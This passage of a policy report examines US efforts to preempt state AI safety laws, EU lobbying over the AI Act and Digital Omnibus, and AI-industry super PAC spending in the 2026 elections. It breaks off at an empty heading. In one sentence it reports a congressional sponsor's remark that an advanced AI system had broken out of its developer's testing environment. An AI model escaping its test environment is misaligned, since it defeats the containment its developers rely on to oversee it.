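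Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025. FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2025) reports that it told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and that California's Democratic attorney general and Florida's Republican governor both pushed back. Although an order avoids every veto point in Congress, it is a weaker tool. It can start lawsuits and attach conditions to some grants, but it can't repeal a state's statute. Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) judged an early draft much weaker than legislation would be.

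Later proposals offered federal duties in exchange for the states' powers. The table sets out the main attempts.

| Date and vehicle | Effect on state laws | Federal duties on developers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to July 2025, budget bill | Ten-year ban on enforcing most AI laws, later cut to five | None | Senate removed it |
| November 2025, defence bill | Another moratorium | None | Leaders gave up |
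| December 2025, executive order | Lawsuits and grant conditions | None | In force |
| June 2026, Obernolte–Trahan draft | Three-year override of laws on model development | Safety frameworks, incident reports, licensed auditors | Sponsors revised it |
| July 2026, FRONTIER Act | Override in three subject areas | Similar duties, plus emergency orders against a model | No final vote |
| September 2026, Senate draft | Override, extent undecided | Duty of care, government power to block a release | Still in negotiation |
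| November 2026, SAFE AI Act outline | None, states may go further | Safety frameworks, incident reports, emergency orders | Outline only |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft AI bill on 4 June 2026. It would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years, but not laws on how people use AI. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". On 16 June, more than 200 state legislators (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and an independent) wrote to Congress asking it to remove the override. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) describes their letter and the criticism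 Trahan faced at home.

The three-year limit matters because the states would have regained their powers when it expired unless Congress passed an extension, so the veto points would have worked in their favor. Under a permanent override, the veto points would have worked against the states, which would have needed a new act of Congress to regain any of their powers.

The sponsors reworked the draft for seven weeks and narrowed the override, according to Capitol Releases, a collection of statements from members of Congress. The resulting bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. States could still regulate the use of AI, protect children and apply their general laws.

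That is a small part of state AI law but most of the content of the three frontier safety laws. How much of those laws would survive depends partly on whether a court would count an existing duty as "new". But a state rule against releasing a dangerous model, like the one Hochul removed, doesn't clearly fall within any of the three areas, so the bill might still allow the kind of state law that companies have fought hardest.

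Another clause shows how drafting can build a veto point into a law. The bill's heaviest duties would fall on developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years. A Commerce Department official could raise these thresholds by regulation after a public consultation, which would exempt more companies, but lowering them would take another act of Congress. Companies seeking exemptions would therefore have an easier route than campaigners seeking wider coverage, though the drafters may simply have expected the cost of training to keep rising.

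Safety groups were divided over the result. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* welcomed the improvement but criticised the remaining override and the lack of a whistleblower channel. Others called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far, including an official at the auditing group AVERI in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases.

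In September the Senate majority leader, John Thune, was negotiating the Senate's own version with Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would have overridden state laws and let the government block an unsafe model, subject to challenge in court, according to a summary of a Reuters report (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Cruz had already cancelled one committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. As a committee chair, he could delay the bill without a vote.

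The direction changed after the November midterms. On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. In a statement published by her office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling", meaning that states could adopt stronger protections.

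By early December 2026, Congress had passed neither a frontier AI safety law nor a law overriding state AI laws. SB 53 was in force, and New York's amended act was due to apply from January 2027. Bills that have not passed when the congressional term ends on 3 January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. The privacy group EPIC has contested each federal move against state AI laws since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

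The same obstacles have therefore preserved the state laws and left developers without binding federal safety rules. Since mid-2025, successive proposals to override the state laws have mostly placed more duties on developers and preempted less state law. Repeated failure in Congress is one likely reason, and events outside Congress are another. When Obernolte and Trahan introduced their bill in July, one of its sponsors pointed out that an advanced system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. Several of the companies had also begun to ask for federal rules.

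### One national rule or many

Developers and their allies argue that 50 sets of rules would be expensive to follow, especially for small firms, and would slow the country down in its competition with China. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, makes a milder case for a single standard that prevents a "patchwork" and gives developers clear rules.

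State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI-related bills in 2025, so the worry has some basis, but most of those bills concerned matters such as deepfakes, hiring and chatbots. The frontier safety laws are few and similar. The Future of Privacy Forum found that the June draft closely tracked the framework of the California, New York and Illinois laws. The key differences it listed were a revenue threshold for developers, the definition of a critical safety incident and the structure of penalties. A large developer could satisfy the overlapping duties by following the strictest version of each, which means reporting within 72 hours and hiring an auditor. The cost would be too small to decide a race with China. Small firms are already mostly exempt because the laws put their main duties on the largest developers.

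A better argument for preemption is that the federal government should decide. If a developer changes its model for the whole country to comply with California law, people in Texas live with a rule they had no vote on. The federal government also has classified information about weapons and cyberattacks, and it already runs the voluntary model tests that Trump set up in June 2026. These are good reasons for Congress to legislate, but they don't by themselves show that it should forbid states to go further, since a federal minimum would use the same expertise.

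Critics point to Congress's record. *Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium on AI Laws*, published by Tech Policy Press, reports that states became the main source of AI rules because Congress had stayed largely inactive. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation and a former member of Congress, argued in a statement that the June draft would turn the current floor into a ceiling while the technology was changing fast. The veto-point argument supports him, because if Congress passed a modest federal law that also barred stricter state ones, any one of the obstacles that have delayed a law until now could prevent Congress from updating it. Companies would need an ally at only one veto point to block an update, and advocates could no longer turn to a friendlier state.

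Trahan's office had an answer to part of this. Under the June draft, state attorneys general and the federal government would jointly enforce the federal rules, an arrangement that the office's *Trahan-Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) compares to the Clean Air Act. Joint enforcement would protect against a federal government that ignored the law, a serious risk under an administration that prefers light regulation, but it would not strengthen a rule that had become too weak for newer models.

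The critics sometimes treat states as more independent of the industry than they have been. Newsom stopped one bill, Hochul cut down another, and Colorado's legislature replaced its law before it applied. States are hard for companies to control because there are many of them, and Illinois could pass an audit rule regardless of what Newsom and Hochul had decided. A federal override with strict duties and an expiry date would keep some of that pressure on companies, because those that wanted to extend the override would have to get a new bill through every stage of Congress.

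## Access points and closed negotiation in the European Union

In the United States, AI companies had the most success lobbying people who could stop a bill, such as governors and committee chairs. No politician in Brussels can veto a law that the EU's legislature has passed, yet companies lobby hundreds of people there. Many of these people cannot block an AI law, but they can soften a definition, propose an amendment or share the latest draft.

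### Access without a veto

According to Ehrlich's *Access Points* (2011), lobbying takes fewer resources when institutions have more access points, meaning people or bodies worth lobbying, so interest groups lobby more. A group that one policymaker turns away can try another, so no policymaker can ask much in return for a hearing. Ehrlich expects policy to become more complex because policymakers insert provisions for particular groups. He also expects it to become more biased, but only if one side is better at lobbying and so gains more when lobbying takes fewer resources.

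The idea began with trade. In *Access to Protection*, Ehrlich (2007) argued that the number of access points explained differences among countries with proportional representation that the electoral system alone could not explain. The book extends the argument to environmental rules, banking rules and tax codes. Nobody seems to have tested it on AI law.

Suppose a company can pay for 60 meetings about a bill and a campaign group can pay for 6. If 6 people have influence over the bill, both can meet all of them, but if 60 do, the group can meet only one in ten. Extra access points can also help the weaker side, though. A campaign group has no chance if one unfriendly minister decides alone, but it would probably find a sympathetic person among 60. Ehrlich's prediction of bias holds only where the company's advantage in meetings outweighs this benefit.

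Access points and veto points often coincide, but not always. A Commission official who drafts an annex can't stop the law, but a company that persuades the official changes the text that everyone else negotiates over. The EU's Court of Justice can annul a law, but companies can't lobby its judges. Unlike veto points, access points can also help companies that want to change an existing law.

### From proposal to law

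The European Commission, the EU's executive, writes the first version of nearly every EU law. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 governments, then each decide what they want changed. Both must approve the same text. Council approval normally takes 15 governments representing at least 65% of the EU's population, and four governments representing more than 35% can block it.

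Negotiators usually settle the differences in trilogues, which are closed meetings between small teams from Parliament and the Council, with the Commission as mediator.

| Stage | Whom companies can lobby | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Commission drafts the law | Officials, commissioners and their staff | Answers to consultations, a list of senior officials' meetings, the finished proposal |
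| Parliament takes a position | The members leading on the bill, committee members, national parties | Amendments, committee debates, votes |
| Council takes a position | National ministries, diplomats, heads of government | The agreed position, but little of the bargaining among officials |
| Trilogues | The negotiators and the governments and parties behind them | Very little until there is a deal |
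| Final approval | Governments and party groups | The text and the votes |

*David and Goliath* (2019), a study of lobbying over EU privacy law, stresses that these bodies have different roles and so call for different strategies. It also notes that lobbying is usually most intense while Parliament is amending a bill, and that interest groups keep lobbying national parties on EU matters. A company that loses in a parliamentary committee can therefore still try a ministry in Berlin or Paris.

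Secrecy in the trilogues probably favours groups with good contacts. A company that hears which clause is under discussion can offer new wording the same day, while a small campaign group may learn of the change only when the deal is announced. But secrecy also makes it harder for lobbyists to punish a negotiator who refuses them, because they can't easily tell which negotiator gave way. Leaks reduce both the advantage for well-connected groups and the protection for negotiators.

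### Lobbying success in Brussels and Washington

The best direct comparison of lobbying in Washington and Brussels predates the AI boom. Mahoney (2007), in *Lobbying Success in the United States and the European Union*, interviewed 149 lobbyists working on a random sample of 47 policy issues in the two capitals. She recorded whether each lobbyist had achieved all, some or none of what they wanted, then compared the results by institution, type of issue and type of group.

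In Washington, business lobbyists did clearly better than citizen groups, and outcomes were more often all or nothing. In Brussels, more groups got part of what they wanted, and business had a smaller advantage. Mahoney attributes the difference to American politicians' need for private money to win elections, which gives them a reason to prefer wealthy interests. Her random sample avoids the usual mistake of studying only famous lobbying battles. But she compares only two political systems, so other differences between Washington and Brussels could also explain the gap. A reviewer of *Brussels Versus the Beltway*, her book on the same subject, concluded that lobbying in the two capitals differs less than people commonly believe.

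In *Lobbying in the European Union*, Klüver (2013) measured lobbying success from documents rather than lobbyists' own accounts. She took the submissions of 2,696 groups to Commission consultations on 56 policy issues and used software that places texts on a scale according to their wording. She counted a group as successful if the policy moved towards its position between the Commission's early plans and the later text. Success depended on the combined strength of everyone lobbying on the same side, measured by the information they supplied, their support among citizens and their economic power. Business groups had no general advantage over citizen groups. In an earlier article, *Die Macht der Informationen*, Klüver (2012) found that information affected success when it came from a whole coalition but not when it came from a single group.

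*When and why does business lose* covers 70 laws that the Commission proposed between 2008 and 2010, and the positions that more than a thousand companies, associations and other groups took on them. Business was less successful overall than citizen groups, but it could protect its interests when few groups opposed it or when Parliament had a restricted role.

These results suggest that AI companies should have struggled to get what they wanted from the AI Act, which attracted many opposing groups and gave Parliament a full say. But all three studies measure success, which isn't the same as influence. Also, if lobbying in Brussels succeeds through information, AI developers may do better than the average industry in these samples.

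### General-purpose models in the AI Act

The AI Act began as a law about uses of AI. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 would have banned some practices and set requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It contained no chapter on general-purpose models, which can serve many uses. This left open whether the developer of such a model should have duties, or whether duties should fall only on the business that put it to a risky use.

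Companies preferred to leave the duties with the businesses using the models. OpenAI, for example, told EU officials in a September 2022 paper, later published by Time magazine, that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (February 2023) reported that both Parliament and the Council had postponed the question of regulating general-purpose AI, and attributed the delay to a lobbying "blitz". The group campaigns against corporate lobbying, and the delay could also have come from uncertainty about a new technology.

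The delay did not help the companies. ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022, and when Parliament settled its position in June 2023, members wanted duties for every developer of a foundation model, their term for large general-purpose models. According to *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024), four trilogues took place between June and October. In October, Spain, which chaired the Council, proposed stricter duties for the most capable models and lighter ones for the rest, and the negotiators broadly accepted this.

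In a joint paper in November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", with no sanctions at first. Developers would publish model cards, short documents describing what a model can do and where it fails. The three governments wanted the law to regulate uses of AI, much as the companies had. Their countries hold about 47% of the EU's population, so they needed only one more government to block the whole Act.

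France and Germany each had a start-up to protect, Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) reports that President Emmanuel Macron openly lobbied for exemptions for open-source developers such as Mistral, and that American technology companies and a German open-source group were among the others who lobbied. Mistral also had a former French digital minister as an adviser. Italy had no comparable company, which suggests that general worries about falling behind in AI also played some part.

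Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023.

| | Parliament, June 2023 | France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | The Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must assess and reduce serious risks | Every foundation-model developer | Nobody under binding rules | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations |
| Documentation | Technical documents and registration in an EU database | Model cards | Technical documents, with an exemption for most open-source models |
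| Penalties | Fines | None at first | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, from August 2026 |

The three governments lost on their main demand, because the Act makes the duties binding. The Act does let developers show compliance by following a code of practice, which resembles the three governments' proposal, but the code operates within the law instead of replacing it. The paper can't be credited with the two levels of duty, since Spain had proposed them first, but it may have helped to narrow the lower level and secure the open-source exemption.

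Mistral's models at the time fell well below the threshold of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, while outside estimates put GPT-4 above it. The deal therefore gave France roughly what a government protecting Mistral would want, at least for a while. Developers now use far more computing power, so the same threshold covers many more companies. In February 2024 all 27 governments accepted the deal, including the three that had threatened it. Blocking the Act would also have meant losing the rules on uses of AI, which they supported.

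The influence here is easier to identify than in most cases because the paper had a date, made a clear demand and came from governments with the votes to back it up. It doesn't show how much of the demand came from the companies. Governments that want a national AI industry can see without being lobbied that rules could burden it. If Macron had adopted Mistral's arguments, that would count as industry influence, though not necessarily as capture.

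Corporate Europe Observatory counted the 2023 meetings about the AI Act and found that 66% of those with members of Parliament and 86% of those with senior Commission officials were with corporate interests. Yet Parliament wanted the strictest rules for foundation models, so these figures can't settle how much the industry influenced the Act.

Researchers have done less to match lobbying positions with the text of the Act. *Language at the Heart of Lobbying Dynamics* (Loehr, 2022) applied computer analysis to the public consultation on the Act, using an approach similar to Klüver's. It could not cover the general-purpose chapter, which negotiators had not yet written. A dissertation by Padeiro examines how Apple, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft lobbied the Council, the body that publishes least about its bargaining. A convincing study of the late changes would need the dated trilogue drafts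 and what companies sent to each government that autumn.

### The Digital Omnibus

The Act's duties were to start in stages, and companies kept lobbying after it passed. On 3 July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Siemens, Philips, Mistral and the chip-equipment maker ASML, asked for a "two-year clock-stop" (Kroet 2025, *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act*). The Sun Malaysia's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* put the number of executives at 46 and reported that they wanted the pause to cover both general-purpose models and high-risk systems.

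Agence Europe reported in *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* that the Commission was not offering a general grace period at that stage, and the duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025 as planned. In November the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The part on AI, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), would postpone the duties on high-risk systems.

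Parliament and the Council both had to agree before 2 August 2026, when most of those duties were due to start. Koever (2026), in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*, describes how the trilogue collapsed in late April because negotiators disagreed over AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. They reached a deal on the night of 6 May. Parliament approved it in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), and the Council gave its final approval on 29 June. The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline.

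| Duties | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and policing | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products, such as medical devices and toys | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| High-risk AI in machinery | August 2027 | The AI Act's duties no longer apply directly; the Commission must write matching ones into machinery law by August 2028 |

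Companies had asked for a two-year delay and got 16 months for high-risk uses, 12 months for products and none for general-purpose models. The law also narrows the definition of a "safety component", which decides whether AI inside a product counts as high-risk. Companies now only have to support their staff in learning about AI, not ensure that they understand it. The law does add some restrictions, including a ban on AI systems for making sexual deepfakes of real people without their consent, after users of the chatbot Grok had produced millions of such images.

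It also gives the Commission's AI Office sole supervision of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. For these systems, companies will have one supervisor to persuade instead of up to 27, which in Ehrlich's terms means fewer access points at the enforcement stage.

Most of the duties that count as AI safety legislation therefore survived. The high-risk rules matter, but many concern unfair decisions or faulty machines. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, give the example of a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a person. They worry that workers will face uncertainty until the Commission writes the machinery rules.

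### What drove the Omnibus

The law's stated reason for the delay is that the technical standards companies would use to comply, and the national authorities meant to check compliance, were late. There is good evidence for this. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by its research service, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that only one of the high-risk standards had appeared by October 2026. The Commission had also said in June 2025, before the chief executives' letter, that it was open to a pause if the tools for compliance weren't ready, according to MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025).

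Missing standards can't explain everything. The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models by October 2026, yet it let the duties for those models start on time and pointed developers to the code of practice. Late standards also don't explain why machinery needed a separate regime or why the duty to train staff became weaker. The law cites overlapping rules and the burden on smaller companies as reasons for those changes, which businesses had also complained about.

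Politicians also spoke of competitiveness. CoinGeek's *EU lawmakers agree provisional deal on simplified AI rules* reports that Marilena Raouna, a deputy minister from Cyprus, which chaired the Council, said the deal would cut companies' costs and strengthen the EU's "overall competitiveness". *Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch research group that studies multinationals, argues that large technology companies spent years promoting the view that regulation means stagnation. If that is right, the competitiveness argument is partly a product of earlier lobbying. But Europe's weak position in AI was real enough to worry officials who had not been lobbied, and the Trump administration was also pressing for lighter rules.

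The most detailed attempt to show influence is Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026), which compares the Commission's proposals with companies' lobbying papers. According to The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026), seven of the eight major changes it traced closely match positions of large technology companies. That count covers the whole omnibus package, including data protection, and a match doesn't show where an idea came from.

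In one of the closest cases, Google asked the German government in August 2025 to let companies refuse requests for personal data that would take a "disproportionate effort". The Commission instead proposed letting companies refuse people who abuse the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. Both changes would weaken the right, but on different grounds, and the German government had itself lobbied for the Commission's version. On automated decisions, the two groups concluded that insurance companies had probably mattered more than technology companies.

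National governments mattered more in the data half of the package, which lawmakers were still negotiating in late 2026. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that on 21 October the Council agreed a position that would make more personal data available for AI training. Duffy (2026), in *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa*, accuses Germany and Ireland of supporting the technology companies' campaign against data protection.

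Critics disagree about how much industry gained from the changes to the Act. Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, reports that industry complained deregulation was too slow, while digital-rights groups complained it went too far. The law professor Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the Act regulates too much and that the EU only bought itself time. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". A delay can still be valuable to a company, since it saves 16 months of compliance costs and leaves time to ask for further changes.

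The veto points that should have protected the AI Act did not stop the Omnibus. The August 2026 date would stand if Parliament and the Council failed to reach a deal, and they briefly had none when the April trilogue collapsed. But without a deal, companies would have faced duties with no agreed way to meet them, which many of the Act's defenders also disliked. The same thing happened to Colorado's AI law. When a law takes effect in stages, its opponents get another chance to change it before each stage.

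The Omnibus adds another access point. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where companies may skip some of the AI Act's duties because other product-safety laws already protect people equally well. The consumer organisation BEUC sees this as a back door for deregulation, according to Koever. The law forbids any reduction in the overall level of protection, and Parliament or the Council can object to the Commission's choices. But companies will be able to seek exemptions by arguing technical details with officials, without a trilogue and with much less public attention.

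### Lobbying without campaign money

AI companies can't fund a super PAC against a member of the European Parliament. Candidates rely mainly on national parties and public money, and voters don't elect commissioners. If Mahoney is right about why business does better in Washington, AI companies should have found the EU harder to influence, and in some ways they did. The EU kept its duties for general-purpose AI despite opposition from three of its largest member governments in 2023 and a request for a pause from 46 chief executives in 2025. Congress still had not passed a comparable law in December 2026.

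That comparison makes the EU look somewhat less open to company influence than it is. The EU has fewer veto points at the final stages than Congress, so it would probably pass more laws even if companies were equally influential in both places. The digital industry also spends €151 million a year on lobbying in Brussels, by the two campaign groups' count, which shows that companies think officials there are worth persuading even without election money.

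Companies lobbied in Europe during drafting, in national capitals and after laws had passed, but they use the same routes in the United States. No study has measured whether European lobbying is heavier because campaign money is scarce. The French case suggests that influence can also come from shared interests. Mistral didn't need to pay for anyone's election, because Macron wanted a French AI company to succeed. Limits on election money don't protect against an interest that a government already shares, and in the EU one government's interest can become a bargaining position for a whole law.

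A better test will come before December 2027. If the missing standards are ready and companies still obtain another postponement, late standards will no longer explain it. If the standards are late again, researchers should look at who was slow to write them, since people from the affected companies sit on the committees that write them.

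## Election money

Candidates for Congress, unlike those for the European Parliament, have to raise their own campaign money. Since 2010, companies have also been free to spend as much as they like on electing or defeating them.

### What the law allows

American companies can't give money to federal candidates. In the 2026 elections, a person could give a candidate at most $3,500 for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election. In January 2010, in Citizens United v. FEC, the Supreme Court ruled that companies may pay for their own campaign advertising. The majority reasoned that if a company doesn't coordinate with the candidate, there is no bargain between them and so no corruption. That March, in SpeechNow.org v. FEC, a federal appeals court extended this reasoning to donations. It held that if independent spending can't corrupt anyone, neither can donations to a group that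 only spends independently, so the government can't cap those donations. This ruling led to super PACs.

Local rules don't keep super PACs out of elections. New York City strictly limits donations and spending in city elections, but super PACs still spent $46 million on its 2025 primary, mostly without success, according to Citizens Union's *How Big Money Lost and Small Donors Won* (2025).

| Country | Company donations | Individual donations | Spending by outside groups |
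|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Banned to candidates, unlimited to super PACs | $3,500 per candidate per election | Unlimited if not coordinated |
| United Kingdom | Unlimited, if the company is registered and does business there | Unlimited | £700 for or against one candidate during the campaign, and under £1 million nationally |
| Canada | Banned | C$1,775 a year to each party, and the same to its candidates and local associations together | About C$600,000 nationally at the 2025 election, and about C$5,000 in any one district |
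| Germany | Unlimited, but parties must promptly report gifts above €35,000 | Unlimited | No general cap |
| France | Banned | €4,600 per election to candidates, €7,500 a year to parties | No paid political advertising in the six months before a vote |

Britain limits how much parties spend, but not how much they receive. A party contesting every seat in Great Britain may spend about £34 million in the year before a general election, less than the crypto industry spent on one US Senate seat in 2026. The government introduced a bill in February 2026 to tighten the test for which companies may donate. Germany has no such spending cap, but its parties can't take more than €1,000 from a donor outside the EU, which rules out large direct donations from American developers.

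### Winning, access and fear

Money might shape AI law by deciding who wins elections, by getting donors a hearing with whoever wins, or by making an example of one legislator so that others keep quiet. Researchers know most about elections, where the effects are smaller than one would expect from the size of campaign budgets. Levitt (1994), in *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending*, compared US House races in which the same two candidates met more than once, to control for differences in their quality, and found that extra spending made very little difference. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact had an average effect of about zero on voters' choices in general elections. They found more persuasion in primaries and ballot measures,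 where voters can't rely on party labels.

Outside money may still tip some races. *The Business of American Democracy* (Klumpp, Mialon and Williams, 2016) found that Citizens United raised Republicans' chances of winning a state house seat by about four percentage points.

The evidence that donors get more access to officials is unusually good because it includes an experiment. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Kalla and Broockman report that an advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices to meet with some of its local members, all of them donors. The group told a random selection of the offices that these members were donors, and those offices made senior officials available three to four times as often as the others. The evidence that contributions change votes is weaker. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), by Ansolabehere,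 de Figueiredo and Snyder, reviewed about 40 studies of contributions and votes. About three-quarters of the estimates showed no significant effect or one in the opposite direction from the one expected.

Fear is the hardest to measure, because a group spends nothing when its threat works. A group with $10 million and a reputation for using it can tell a legislator that it will back an opponent if a bill goes forward. If the legislator drops the bill, no filing shows a payment. *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (Chamon and Kaplan, 2013) presents a model of such threats. In the model, visible contributions are a small part of an interest group's influence, and groups with a narrow interest give mainly to candidates who are going to win easily. Data on US House elections from 1984 to 1990 fitted that prediction.

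Gilens, Patterson and Haines (2021) measured the combined effect in *Campaign Finance Regulations and Public Policy*, using Citizens United as a natural experiment. States that lost their bans on corporate spending then adopted more business-friendly policies on matters that broadly affect companies, while their policies on other matters did not change. This is the best evidence that such spending changes policy, but it can't show how the spending affected policy, and none of the policies concerned advanced AI.

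### Fairshake

The AI industry copied its approach to election spending from cryptocurrency companies. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how Fairshake, the main crypto super PAC, raised a huge fund, punished candidates who wanted tougher rules, and supported friendly candidates in both parties.

In 2024 crypto groups spent about $133 million on 67 House and Senate seats. Their largest target was Sherrod Brown of Ohio, the chair of the Senate banking committee, who lost after they spent $40 million on his race. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) quotes Coinbase's chief executive boasting that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career". The groups' advertisements avoided mentioning crypto, as Fortune (2024) noted, so the result is weak evidence of what voters thought of the industry.

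In July 2025 Congress passed the GENIUS Act, which gave the industry the rules it wanted for stablecoins, digital tokens tied to a currency. The act's passage is weak evidence that members feared Fairshake, because Republicans by then controlled Congress and Trump favoured the bill. House votes on two similar bills to regulate crypto markets allow a closer comparison. In May 2024, before Brown's defeat, 71 House Democrats voted for the first. In July 2025, 78 voted for the second, the CLARITY Act. The small increase suggests that Brown's defeat frightened few House Democrats into supporting the industry. However, Fairshake had already spent about $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary in March 2024, so some members may have been wary before either vote.

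Fairshake's win rate has never been good evidence of its power. A spokesman claimed that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races in 2026. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to losers. The worst result was in Ohio, where crypto groups spent $64 million to keep Brown from returning to the Senate, and he won. White argues that much of the network's leverage came from lawmakers' fear, and that they now have less reason to be afraid.

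### Two networks

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. Its largest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It supports light regulation and one national standard that overrides state laws. It works through Think Big in Democratic races and American Mission in Republican ones.

Public First formed a few months later to oppose it and push for stronger safeguards. It too has an arm for each party, one called Jobs and Democracy and the other Defending Our Values. Its head is Brad Carson, who criticised the June draft of the federal bill for overriding state laws. The common description of it as Anthropic's super PAC is only partly right. Dario Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition, Sledge reports, that the money not be spent on elections, though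 such a gift can free up other money for campaigns. Carson told the Associated Press that he had raised $30 million elsewhere before Anthropic contributed $20 million (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*).

The writer Molly White's tracker counted $79 million in AI super PAC spending across 68 House and Senate seats. About $50 million of it helped Democrats and $29 million helped Republicans, according to her *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (2026). The donors gave far more. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) put their gifts to super PACs and nonprofits at over $180 million by September. The difference is partly unspent money and partly spending that doesn't count as campaigning for a candidate.

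Voters can't always trace even the money that groups report. In May, Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint alleging that Leading the Future's two arms had paid for services through shell companies. Its *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) describes this as a way to conceal how they spent their money.

The networks' early results were mixed. American Mission helped three candidates win crowded Republican primaries in Texas and paid for nearly half the advertising for one of them, Chris Gober (The Texas Tribune, 2026). In Illinois, AI and crypto groups spent nearly $20 million on the Democratic primaries and mostly lost (Brown, 2026).

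### The Bores race

Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, ran in June's Democratic primary for the Manhattan seat that Jerry Nadler was giving up. Think Big attacked him early. Public First's Democratic arm and a super PAC funded by Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire and Anthropic investor, then defended him. Micah Lasher won with about 39% of the vote to Bores's 35%, according to the unofficial count in PoliticsNY's *Micah Lasher wins NY-12 Democratic primary to succeed longtime Rep. Jerry Nadler* (2026).

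Reported totals for the race range from under $10 million to over $40 million. Most of the difference comes from the date of each total and the committees it covers. As an election approaches, super PACs report large purchases within a day or two, so the totals rise quickly. An early snapshot in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* shows $4.2 million spent against Bores and $5.5 million spent for him. A week before the vote, the Associated Press reported $7.6 million spent against him.

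| Amount | What it covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| $8.1 million | Think Big, against Bores | Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* |
| $21.3 million | Both networks, for and against | Sledge |
| About $18 million | Public First's network and Larsen's super PAC, for Bores | City & State (2026), from Politico |
| Over $39 million | All outside groups, including $10 million from Michael Bloomberg for Lasher | Gothamist |

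Think Big spent $8.1 million of the two networks' $21.3 million, which leaves about $13 million from Public First. Larsen's super PAC and smaller committees would account for the other $5 million or so in Politico's figure. That makes the AI-related total about $26 million. Bloomberg's money brings it to $36 million, leaving around $3 million from others. Sataua gives a higher figure for Public First, about $15 million, perhaps because her count includes one of the smaller committees. On Sledge's figures, this contest took about 42% of what the two networks spent on all the primaries.

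Bores's side outspent Think Big by more than two to one and lost, so the race is a poor example of industry money buying a seat. Lasher also had Nadler's backing and Bloomberg's $10 million. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before the attacks began, and argued that the backlash nearly won him the seat. That may be true, but $18 million of favourable advertising would also raise an obscure candidate's poll numbers.

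### The retreat and November

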